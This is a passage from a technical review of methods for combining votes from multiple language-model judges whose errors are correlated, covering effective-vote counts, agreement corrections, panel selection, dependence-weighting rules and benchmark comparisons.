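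A larger panel produced nearly the same result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models the same three labelling tasks and found that the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

They also measured how well the panel reproduces the spread of human opinion, for example 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for the third. By that standard, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. So a panel's effective number depends on the task and on how error is defined.

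*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The language models shared many of the classifiers' errors despite these differences in design. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models from the same companies also made these errors.

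Part of this overlap may come from how people and models use rating scales. On six of the seven rating tasks, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. An aggregator could correct a uniform shift if it had enough human ratings to estimate it.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each given three different prompts, checked facts about products against the product descriptions. The resulting 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge. An expert reviewed 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed and found no errors.

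That review covered only labels that also matched the one assigned when the example was generated, so the judges' agreement was not the only evidence for them. Finding no errors in 100 labels is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. But the contrast with MNLI, where 9.1% of unanimous answers were wrong, shows that the reliability of unanimous votes can differ greatly between panels with similar effective numbers. An aggregator should measure the accuracy of unanimous answers directly.

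### When two models are both wrong

Panels of nine or 32 judges include only a small share of the available models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

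| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong options are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The baseline is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options rather than four.

Shared developers, shared architectures and higher accuracy all increased the overlap. On Helm, two models from the same company matched 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about five points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

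The baseline does not account for popular misconceptions. If 75% of the wrong answers to a typical four-option question fall on one option and the rest are split evenly, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time. The 60% on Helm is therefore weak evidence that the models copy one another or think alike, although shared errors still make majority voting less reliable.

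Faulty answer keys can also inflate the figure. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six others. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test. An aggregator should check the key before counting such cases as shared mistakes.

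### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Raw agreement rises with accuracy even when models are independent. At 90% accuracy, two independent models are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% at 50% accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which removes this expected overlap:

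error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the two models with 90% accuracy overlap in this way on 90% of questions, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Two models with 50% accuracy have the same error consistency if they overlap on 72% of questions. When two models have equal accuracy, their error consistency equals the error correlation ρ.

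The correction can be large in practice. *ComplexIF* (2026), which tests whether models follow many instructions at once, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B as judges. Each pair gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of items. But each judge passed about 90% of items, so two judges would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the correction above, was between 0.53 and 0.64. Kappa is calculated without an answer key, so it cannot separate agreement on correct verdicts from agreement on mistakes.

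Error consistency has a weakness of its own, because it counts two *different* wrong answers as overlap. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called CAPA, which counts them as disagreement. Its expected agreement comes from the formula already used for grouping voices, extended to unequal accuracies p₁ and p₂ and to k options:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

For two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.653. If they give the same answer 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that put 51% and 49% on yes count as almost identical even though their answers differ.

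Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Because CAPA already corrects for the overlap that accuracy alone produces, this means the more accurate models were also more similar in their mistakes.

Similarity also affects how one model grades another. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% and Llama 3.1-70B scored 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice tests. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to score higher, even after controlling for their accuracy. Approval from a similar model is therefore weaker evidence than approval from an equally good but less similar one.

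### How much question difficulty explains

Shared mistakes may only reflect which questions are hard, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model. Suppose every model is right 95% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 45% of the time on the hard half, and the models err independently within each half. Each is right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two is 0.30. Nine such models would have an effective number of 2.7, even with no shared training or copying.

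In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this explanation on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They treated each model's chance of answering correctly as depending on its ability and the question's difficulty, and estimated both from the answers. After this adjustment, most of the correlation that earlier methods had found disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

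However, the result depended on which models they included. When they used only OpenAI's models, they found no clear correlation beyond what difficulty explained. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. If all the models in a dataset fail on the same questions, the method treats those questions as hard, so it can detect a shared blind spot only if the dataset includes a model that gets them right.

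Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of hidden question properties can explain away any pattern of correlation. They recommend that analysts decide in advance what their baseline may explain, then check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. In the Hugging Face data, a more detailed analysis found that models clustered more by developer and family than by subject strength, which is evidence of real similarity. The Helm data were inconclusive.

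The right baseline depends on the aggregator's purpose. When the purpose is to decide how far to trust a vote, the measured correlation should not be adjusted for question difficulty, because the aggregator usually cannot tell which new questions are hard. The decision to replace a panel member depends on whether any available model succeeds where the current members fail.

### Choosing the members of a panel

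If models erred independently, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove this in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* and propose a method for correlated models. They start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one that gives the most further information about the right answer, given the answers of those already chosen. Bara uses the same quantity, I(Θ; Z | R), to decide whether a report adds anything. Turkmen and colleagues estimate it from labelled questions.

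In one test, 12 models answered medical exam questions converted to true-or-false form. Ranking by accuracy put four OpenAI models first. The information method selected GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although those three were right only 73% to 77% of the time. Its panel of five was wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models.

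A third method penalised any overlap between models' answers. After GPT-5-chat, it selected Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, which were right only 66% and 67% of the time, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Penalising all overlap leads to selecting inaccurate models because accurate models overlap by giving the same correct answers.

All these differences are small. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so four extra models prevented fewer than one error per 100 questions. *SLMJury* (2026) reports an even smaller gain among small models that judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

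Turkmen and colleagues derive a limit that helps explain this. In their model, each question has a hidden score, which is partly shared by all the models and partly private to each, and a model errs when its score falls below a threshold. With unlimited models, only the shared part matters. If each model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation r, the error rate cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r)

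Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The average r on the medical questions was 0.55. With that value, no number of models with 75% accuracy could get the error rate below 18%. (This r describes the hidden scores, so an aggregator should not replace it with the error correlation ρ.)

Replacing one or two members is sometimes enough to make a panel more accurate and its errors more varied. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each of four datasets and replaced at most two. In all eight cases, they found a panel that improved on both measures, with accuracy rising by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Searching through many panels favours those that happened to do well on the test items, so gains this small need checking on new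 questions.

Choosing one model per company is easier than measuring independence, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Scarinci and colleagues' tests, three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. *AURA-Eval* (2026) also credits the quality of its panel to the variety of vendors. Its panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 74.7% of the time. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o, a second OpenAI model, gave 74.4%. On a test of 243 samples, that difference is too small to support the rule.

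### When the weaker model is the better addition

A less accurate model can correct some of a stronger model's mistakes, but it can also outvote or dilute some of the stronger model's right answers. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, calculates when the corrections outweigh the losses. The *rescue* share is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and the *damage* share is the share that only the stronger model gets right. If the stronger model is right with probability p and the weaker with probability q, the damage share always exceeds the rescue share by the accuracy gap, p − q.

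The ordinary error correlation is a poor guide to the rescue share because its maximum depends on the two accuracies. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.41. A value of 0.41 looks moderate, but for this pair it means that the weaker model never succeeds where the stronger one fails. Ali therefore divides the correlation by its maximum. With this adjusted correlation, written φ (phi), the rescue share is

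q × (1 − p) × (1 − φ)

Ali had ten open-weight models answer 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, 24 times each. For every pair, the stronger model received 60% of the vote and the weaker 40%. On average, the combined vote corrected 33.8% of the rescue questions and spoiled 16.5% of the damage questions. The expected gain is therefore about

0.338 × rescue − 0.165 × damage

The table applies this to a stronger model that answers 70% of questions correctly. Adjusted correlations on SuperGPQA ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, so the last row describes a partner more independent than any Ali found there.

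| Weaker model's accuracy | Adjusted correlation | Rescue questions | Damage questions | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.78 | 4.6 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| 65% | 0.48 | 10.1 | 15.1 | +0.9 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 9.4 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 0 | 18.0 | 28.0 | +1.5 |

The 65% model is a better partner than the 69% model because it can correct more than twice as many mistakes. At 60%, the same adjusted correlation is no longer low enough to make up for the lost accuracy. At these rates, the weaker model helps only if the rescue share is at least about as large as the accuracy gap.

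This formula ranked the SuperGPQA pairs well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual gains. Ali applied it with the same two rates to GPQA Diamond and to 98 digital-forensics questions that the models investigated with software tools. The rank correlation was 0.51 on GPQA Diamond and 0.84 on the forensics questions. The unadjusted correlation had almost no power to predict gains on any of the three sets. The formula is better for ranking possible partners than for forecasting the size of the gain, because its forecasts on GPQA Diamond were slightly less accurate than assuming no gain.

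The 60:40 vote did not help most pairs. It raised accuracy for 20 of the 45 pairs on SuperGPQA, 11 on GPQA Diamond and seven on the forensics questions. For 35 pairs on the forensics questions, none of the 25 vote weights Ali tried improved on the stronger model alone.

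## Choosing weights for voices that share a source

Ali's 60:40 vote gave the weaker of two models a fixed share of the decision. A panel that mixes copies, related models and unrelated ones needs a weight for every voice. The best rule for setting them depends on what the aggregator knows about the shared sources.

If the voices were conditionally independent, their accuracy would be enough. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best rule for a question with K options gives a voice that is right with probability x a weight of

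log[(K − 1) × x / (1 − x)]

and chooses the option with the largest total. (They shuffle the options first, which spreads each voice's errors evenly over the wrong labels.) On a yes-or-no question, a voice that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85 and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, so the better voice outweighs two of the others but not three. A voice that guesses gets zero. These weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios used earlier, such as 7/3, so adding weights has the same effect as multiplying odds.

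### Known groups

Once the aggregator has used records or past answers to sort the voices into groups, the simplest rule is to give each group one vote, which goes to the answer most of its members chose. This is exactly right for perfect copies, but it ignores any split within a group. Giving each of a group's k members a weight of 1/k takes the split into account.

The two rules can give different results. If a group of six splits four to two for "yes", and three independent voices split two to one for "no", one vote per group produces a 2–2 tie. With weights of 1/k, "no" wins by 2.33 votes (2/6 + 2) to 1.67 (4/6 + 1).

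Berti-Equille explains the 1/k weight in terms of likelihoods. Six copies of a voice with 70% accuracy would contribute the factor 7/3 six times, and raising each factor to the power 1/6 leaves a single 7/3. Both rules assume that a group is worth one voice. If the six members are actually independent, the aggregator discards most of their evidence.

Groups can also overlap, as when an agent shares a model with one agent and a document with another. Berti-Equille's agreement-based version therefore gives each agent a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other agents it agrees with unusually often. If B agrees unusually often with both A and C, but A and C seldom agree with each other, A and C each get a weight of 1/2 and B gets 1/3.

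Most groups are worth more than one voice and less than k. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes multiplying the weight of each member by

1 / [1 + ρ(k − 1)]

where ρ is the average correlation between members' answers once the right answer is fixed. The group then counts as k / [1 + ρ(k − 1)] voices, which is the effective number of voices applied to one group at a time.

In the nine-voice example, six related accounts say yes and three independent ones say no. If ρ is 0.2, each of the six has a weight of 1/2, so together they count as three voices and the result is a tie. If ρ is 0.4, they count as two voices. The odds for yes are then (7/3)² × (3/7)³ = 3/7, which is a probability of 0.30.

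The formula comes from the variance of an average and is only approximate for yes-or-no votes. Wu calls it a heuristic, does not claim it is exact between ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, and has not tested it. The table compares it with exact answers for two kinds of dependence. In one, the six accounts share an accuracy that varies smoothly from question to question, following a beta distribution. In the other, all six sometimes repeat a common signal.

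| ρ | The six count as | Probability of yes, by the discount | Exact, if shared accuracy varies smoothly | Exact, with a common signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The discount works well when accuracy varies smoothly, but it gives far too much weight to a unanimous group that may be repeating one signal. In that case, "yes" no longer leads once ρ passes 0.034. The discount also reduces the weight of a split group as much as that of a unanimous one, even though the members of a split group can't all be repeating one signal.

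If all the voices on a panel are equally correlated with each other, the discount lowers the aggregator's confidence but cannot change which answer has more weight behind it. For example, with nine voices at 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.39 (the average Kohli measured on MNLI), the discount lowers the probability that a six-to-three majority is right from 0.93 to about 0.65.

Wu also counts it as evidence when a source does not name a fault. Suppose each source names a fault 90% of the time when it is present and 20% of the time when it is absent, and the fault has a prior probability of 20%. If two of three independent sources name it, the probability that it is present is 0.39. If two of six independent sources name it, the probability is 0.001, because four did not. A rule that counts only the sources that name the fault would treat these cases alike. The discount also applies to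 sources that do not name the fault, so if the six sources form one group with ρ = 0.4, the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.04.

### Known similarity without clear groups

Sometimes the aggregator can measure how alike two voices are but has no good place to draw the line between copies and strangers. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, address this problem for news feeds, where one party can post thousands of variations on a message. Their method takes a distance between every two posts and returns a weight for each post, which is the probability of showing it. The weights must meet five conditions:

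- Every post has some weight.
- Posts in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
- Posts that are close together have similar weights.
- Small changes in the distances change the weights only slightly.
- Adding near-copies of a post hardly affects posts farther away than a chosen distance α.

They call such a rule *clone-robust*. To construct one, they choose a radius r and link every pair of posts at most r apart. Posts that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other posts form a class. Each class gets an equal share of the weight, split equally among its members. They repeat this for every radius from 0 to α and average the results, so the weights don't depend on a single threshold for what counts as a copy.

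Suppose a campaign's messages are all 0.1 apart, α is 0.5, one unrelated post is farther than α from the campaign, and every radius has equal importance. For the 20% of radii below 0.1, every message is its own class. For the other 80%, the campaign is one class and gets half the weight.

| Messages in the campaign | Campaign's share with equal weights | Campaign's share with clone-robust weights |
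|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 10 | 91% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 60% |

No number of messages can raise the share above 60%. Berriaud and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If there were n posts before the campaign, and all its variants are within a distance s of the message it promotes, then with equal importance for every radius its share is at most

(original weight of the posts within α of that message) + 2n² × s/α

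The number of variants does not appear in the formula, but the bound is loose. In the example, the last term alone is 1.6, so the bound permits any share. With 100 original posts, s would have to be less than 1/20,000 of α to bring that term below 1. The rule may perform much better than the bound guarantees, as it does in the example, but an aggregator should calculate the weights for its own data before relying on the rule.

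An attacker can escape the discount by spreading the messages farther apart, as Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge. Honest agreement may be a bigger problem for an aggregator of opinions. If it measures distance by the wording of very short answers, eight independent voices that say "yes" look identical, and a single "no" gets as much weight as all eight combined. It is safer to measure distance from past answers or provenance records than from the opinion being weighed.

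Near-copies can also outweigh the post they imitate. Suppose an attacker posts 999 versions of an honest report, each with the claim reversed. If the distance measure treats all 1,000 as similar, they share the weight of one report, and 99.9% of it goes to the false versions. The measure therefore needs to place opposite claims far apart, however similar their wording.

Clone-robust weights always add up to one, so they divide influence but don't measure the total amount of evidence. They also don't reflect accuracy, which the aggregator must account for separately.

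### Numerical estimates with unknown dependence

An aggregator of numerical estimates may know how large each source's errors usually are but not how different sources' errors are related. *Covariance intersection*, a method from tracking and navigation, is a safe way to combine the estimates in this case. It suits reports that estimate several quantities at once, such as a firm's revenue and its costs. Each report comes with a covariance matrix, a table of the variance of the error in each quantity and the covariances between those errors.

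If reports a and b have covariance matrices A and B, the combined report c has a matrix C, where

C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C × [ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The aggregator picks the ω between 0 and 1 that minimizes the total variance in C. If the reports were independent, it would add A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ in full. Here the multipliers add up to one, so the aggregator never gives two reports the precision of two independent ones. With ω = 1/2, this is the 1/k rule for a group of two.

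Suppose report A is good on revenue and report B is good on costs, with all figures in millions and no correlation between the two errors within a report:

| | Revenue | Variance | Costs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 100 | 4 | 70 | 16 |
| Report B | 110 | 16 | 60 | 4 |
| Combined, ω = 1/2 | 102 | 6.4 | 62 | 6.4 |

The combined estimate of profit is 40, and its variance is at most 12.8 no matter how the errors in reports A and B are related. Either report alone would estimate profit with a variance of 20. If the aggregator knew the reports were independent, it could claim a variance of 6.4. For revenue alone, report A's figure would be better than the combined one.

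For any single quantity, setting ω to 0 or 1 gives the smallest guaranteed variance, so the method keeps the more precise estimate. If all the estimates are equally precise, the aggregator can average them but can claim only the precision of one. That caution would lose little information with Bara's 32 reports on one memo, but it would waste most of the information in 32 independent reports on separate memos.

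The guarantee also requires that no source understates its own errors. An overconfident source receives too much weight and makes the combined estimate overconfident too. The aggregator should therefore measure the variances on questions with known answers. Wu avoids using a model's stated confidence because it is often poorly calibrated.

### Accuracy learned from agreement

An aggregator that has many answers but no labelled questions can try to learn the weights from the answers. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the right answers and the voices' error rates together. In the simplified version that Berti-Equille uses, each voice has a single accuracy, and all the accuracies start out equal. The method takes a vote, estimates each voice's accuracy from how well its answers match the result, recalculates the weights and votes again. It stops when the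 answers no longer change.

The method assumes conditional independence, so it gives more weight to agents that agree with one another. In the earlier example, six identical agents are right on 60 of 100 questions, and three independent agents are each right on 80. The six win every first vote, so if the questions are yes-or-no, the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the independent agents' accuracy at 56%. The six then carry even more weight in the next round, so later rounds never correct the first vote's mistakes.

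Berti-Equille multiplies each agent's contribution by its dependence weight before the first vote. If each of the six agents in the group has a weight of 1/6 and a coin toss settles ties, the first vote is right on about 85 questions. Comparing each agent's answers with that result gives estimated accuracies of 68% for the group and 80% for the independent agents. These estimates are close to the truth and correctly rank the independent agents higher. Berti-Equille describes the weights as a correction added to the model, which does not itself explain why the agents agree.

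Ai and colleagues learn accuracy from pairs of voices instead. They call this second-order information, because it concerns what one voice's answer predicts about another's. If two independent voices with accuracies x₁ and x₂ agree on a share a₁₂ of yes-or-no questions, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1)

With three voices there are three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies:

(2x₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

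If every pair agrees on 58% of questions, each voice must be right 70% of the time, assuming all three do better than guessing. Ai and colleagues find the accuracies that best fit all the pairs' agreement rates at once and put them into the weight formula at the start of this section.

Now suppose the first two voices are copies and the third is independent, with all three still right 70% of the time. The copies agree on every question, and each agrees with the third on 58%. The equations then estimate the copies' accuracy at 100% and the independent voice's at 58%. This happens because the method estimates accuracy from the correlation between voices and can't separate out correlation that comes from copying.

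Their other method, inverse surprising popularity, has the same weakness. It scores each option by taking its votes and subtracting the number expected if the other agents had answered differently. In their example, two agents are always right, two guess, and the vote splits two against two. The two accurate agents never disagree, so if one had answered differently, the other would be expected to do the same. Their option scores 1/3 and the other scores −1/3, so the method chooses correctly. But if two copies of a third guesser replaced the accurate pair, they would also always agree with each other and match the remaining agents half the time. The method would give their option the same score, even though both options would be equally likely to be right.

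Ai and colleagues extend their results to voices that find the same questions hard, but the voices must still be independent on any one question, and each must do better than guessing. These conditions exclude questions that mislead every voice, where shared sources do the most harm.

### Votes that influence the meaning of other votes

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build dependence into the model itself. An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, describes many yes-or-no variables that affect one another in pairs. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j says yes and 0 if it says no. For each possible right answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

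exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The first sum covers the judges, and hⱼ sets how readily judge j says yes. The second covers the pairs, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to say yes together and negative if they tend not to.

If the pair terms are the same whether the right answer is yes or no, they cancel when the aggregator compares the two possibilities. The best rule is then a weighted vote, in which judge j's weight is the difference between its two values of h. A positive weight means a yes vote is evidence that the right answer is yes. These weights can be very different from the ones accuracy suggests, as the paper shows with a three-judge example in which judges 1 and 3 tend to say yes together, while judge 2 tends not to join them.

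| Judge | Says yes if the answer is yes | Says yes if the answer is no | Weight, assuming independence | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 92% | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 38% | 3% | +3.1 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 25% | 98% | −4.9 | −6.3 |

Judge 2's weight changes sign when the aggregator also has the votes of judges 1 and 3. On its own, a yes from judge 2 is evidence for yes, largely because it suggests that judges 1 and 3 voted no, as they often do when the answer is yes. Once their votes are included, that information is already counted, and the rest of judge 2's yes is evidence for no. If judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the correct probability of yes is 0.038. An aggregator that uses every percentage in the table but assumes independence calculates 0.968.

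The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote for the wrong answer, and this combination of votes occurs on only about 0.25% of questions.

If the pair terms depend on the right answer, they no longer cancel, and the best rule may not be a weighted vote at all. This could happen if one kind of item sets off the same refusal or hallucination in several judges. Imagine a very large panel that behaves as follows:

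| Right answer | How often | Judges who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | Always | 25% |
| Yes | 85% of the time | 93% |
| Yes | 15% of the time | 7% |

Each judge is right 75% of the time when the answer is no and about 80% of the time when it is yes. Yet the answer is yes when only 7% of the judges say yes, and no when 25% do. Any weighted vote that correctly answers no in the 25% case and yes when nearly all the judges say yes will get the 7% case wrong, because fewer yes votes can only push it further towards no. The best rule answers yes whenever the panel is nearly unanimous, in either direction. An aggregator can express that rule only if it includes products of votes, JⱼJₖ, which record whether pairs of judges agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, on panels of this kind, the error rate of a rule that assumes independence stays above zero however many judges are added, while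 the best rule's error rate falls to zero.

These results assume that the aggregator knows h and W. In practice, the method has to estimate them from unlabelled votes. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between estimating the right answers and refitting the model. It refits the model by predicting each judge's vote from the other judges' votes. The paper does not prove that this procedure finds the best rule.

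Fitting the full model also takes a lot of data. With six judges, it has 43 numbers to estimate, compared with 13 for a model that gives each judge its own two error rates and has no pair terms. With only three judges, the full model has 13 unknowns, but the eight possible vote patterns give only seven independent frequencies, so many different sets of values fit equally well. Using the same pair terms for both answers reduces the number of unknowns, and a few labelled questions can show whether the fitted model treats a shared error as the truth.

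### Hidden influences on scores

Judges who give scores may all respond to something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) call these other influences confounders and treat them, along with quality, as hidden factors behind the scores. They aim to separate the factors without labels and keep only quality.

For numerical scores, they start from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how closely two judges are linked when the other judges' scores are held fixed. They split this matrix into a sparse part, whose few nonzero entries represent direct links between particular judges, and a part that captures a few patterns running through the whole panel. They attribute each pattern to a hidden factor, treat the strongest as quality, and weight each judge by how strongly that judge's scores follow it.

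A second version of the method, for binary judgments and preferences, sorts the judges into three sets with no strong direct links between them and examines how the scores from all three vary together. From this it estimates the average scores for each combination of quality (high or low) and confounder (present or absent). It can then calculate the probability that each item is high quality.

The weights depend on choosing the factor that represents quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality produces the strongest shared variation in the judges' scores, while confounders are weaker or affect fewer judges. If length affects the scores more than quality does, the method will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that most favor long answers. They suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings, or preferring the factor that affects the judges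 most evenly. Checking for evenness would not help if every judge favored long answers equally.

A confounder that affects every judge is also hard to separate from quality. The exact version of their proof requires the factors' patterns across the judges to be at right angles. If four judges all respond equally to quality, a pattern at right angles to that must raise some judges' scores and lower others'. A taste for length that raises all four scores equally has the same pattern as quality. The proof tolerates small departures from the right-angle condition, but identical patterns are the largest departure possible.

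In a set of peer reviews, one of the confounders found had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. A correlation like this helps an aggregator interpret the confounder, but it doesn't prove that length caused the scores, and longer reviews may also be better.

### Matching the rule to what is known

| What the aggregator knows | Rule | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voice's accuracy, and that the voices are independent | Weight of log[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)] | Conditional independence | Counts copies in full |
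| Groups of near-perfect copies | One vote per group, or 1/k per member | A group is worth one voice | Wastes evidence if the members are partly independent |
| Groups and their correlation | Discount of 1/[1 + ρ(k − 1)] | Correlation captures the dependence | Too generous when a unanimous group repeats one signal |
| Distances between voices, but no clear groups | Clone-robust weights | Closeness reflects a shared source | Merges honest agreement and misses copies that are far apart |
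| Error sizes of numerical estimates, but not their correlation | Covariance intersection | No source understates its errors | Gains little from sources that are in fact independent |
| Many unlabelled answers from independent voices | Dawid–Skene or second-order methods | Agreement reflects accuracy | Rewards a group that agrees |
| Many unlabelled yes-or-no votes from dependent judges | Ising model | Pair terms describe the dependence | Fits poorly with few judges or questions |
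| Many unlabelled scores with shared biases | CARE | Quality is the strongest shared factor | Mistakes a strong bias for quality |

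## Testing whether the discount helps or hurts

Discounting can make a panel worse even when the aggregator has identified every group correctly. Suppose six copies of one model answer yes and three independent voices answer no. The copies are right 90% of the time and the other voices 60%. If each group gets one equal vote, no wins by three to one. But the odds for yes are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)^3 = 9 × 8/27 ≈ 2.67

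which is a probability of 0.727. The aggregator was right to count the copies once, but it gave that one voice no more weight than each of three much weaker ones. A plain majority vote would have chosen yes, although only because it counted the same opinion six times.

The table shows how often each rule would be right over many yes-or-no questions if a coin toss settled ties.

| Panel | Majority vote | One vote per group | One vote per group, weighted by accuracy |
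|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies at 90%, three independent voices at 60% | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| Six copies at 60%, three independent voices at 90% | 60% | 93% | 97% |

The last rule requires knowing how accurate each voice is. Without that information, the choice is between the first two rules, and the better one depends on whether the copies are more or less accurate than the other voices.

### Thirteen agents on four benchmarks

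Berti-Equille compared these choices using the 13 agents whose agreement had revealed their base models. The benchmarks were MMLU, SciQ, ARC and TruthfulQA. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions. Each benchmark had 100 to 160 questions, and each figure below is an average over 40 random halves of the questions.

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
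| Majority vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Discount by base model | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Discount by agreement | 71.6% | 96.9% | 61.5% | 83.2% |
| Same method, no discount | 51.3% | 96.9% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Best agent, chosen on the other half | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

Neither discount used labelled questions. Both improved on majority vote by a statistically significant amount on MMLU, but neither differed significantly from it on the other benchmarks. On a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions, discounting by base model raised accuracy from 67.4% to 70.7%, which was also significant.

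The mix of agents explains much of this. On MMLU, the six Llama agents were right 43% to 49% of the time, the four Qwen agents 76% to 83%, and the other three agents 61% to 63%. The discount cut the Llama agents' share from six of 13 votes to one of five. On TruthfulQA, Mistral, Phi and Gemma were right only 44% to 56% of the time, no better than the Llama agents, but the discount gave them three of the five votes. It also cut the Qwen agents' share from 31% to 20%, although they were by far the most accurate.

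Without a discount, methods that learned accuracy from agreement did badly on MMLU. Dawid–Skene's answers matched the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. On simulated data with 13 independent agents, the same method was right 99.2% of the time, against 97.8% for majority vote, so dependence caused the failure. With the agreement discount, Berti-Equille's method ranked the agents almost in order of their true accuracy on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.94, against −0.62 for Dawid–Skene). An aggregator could use that ranking to decide which agents to keep, even if it never used the method's combined answers.

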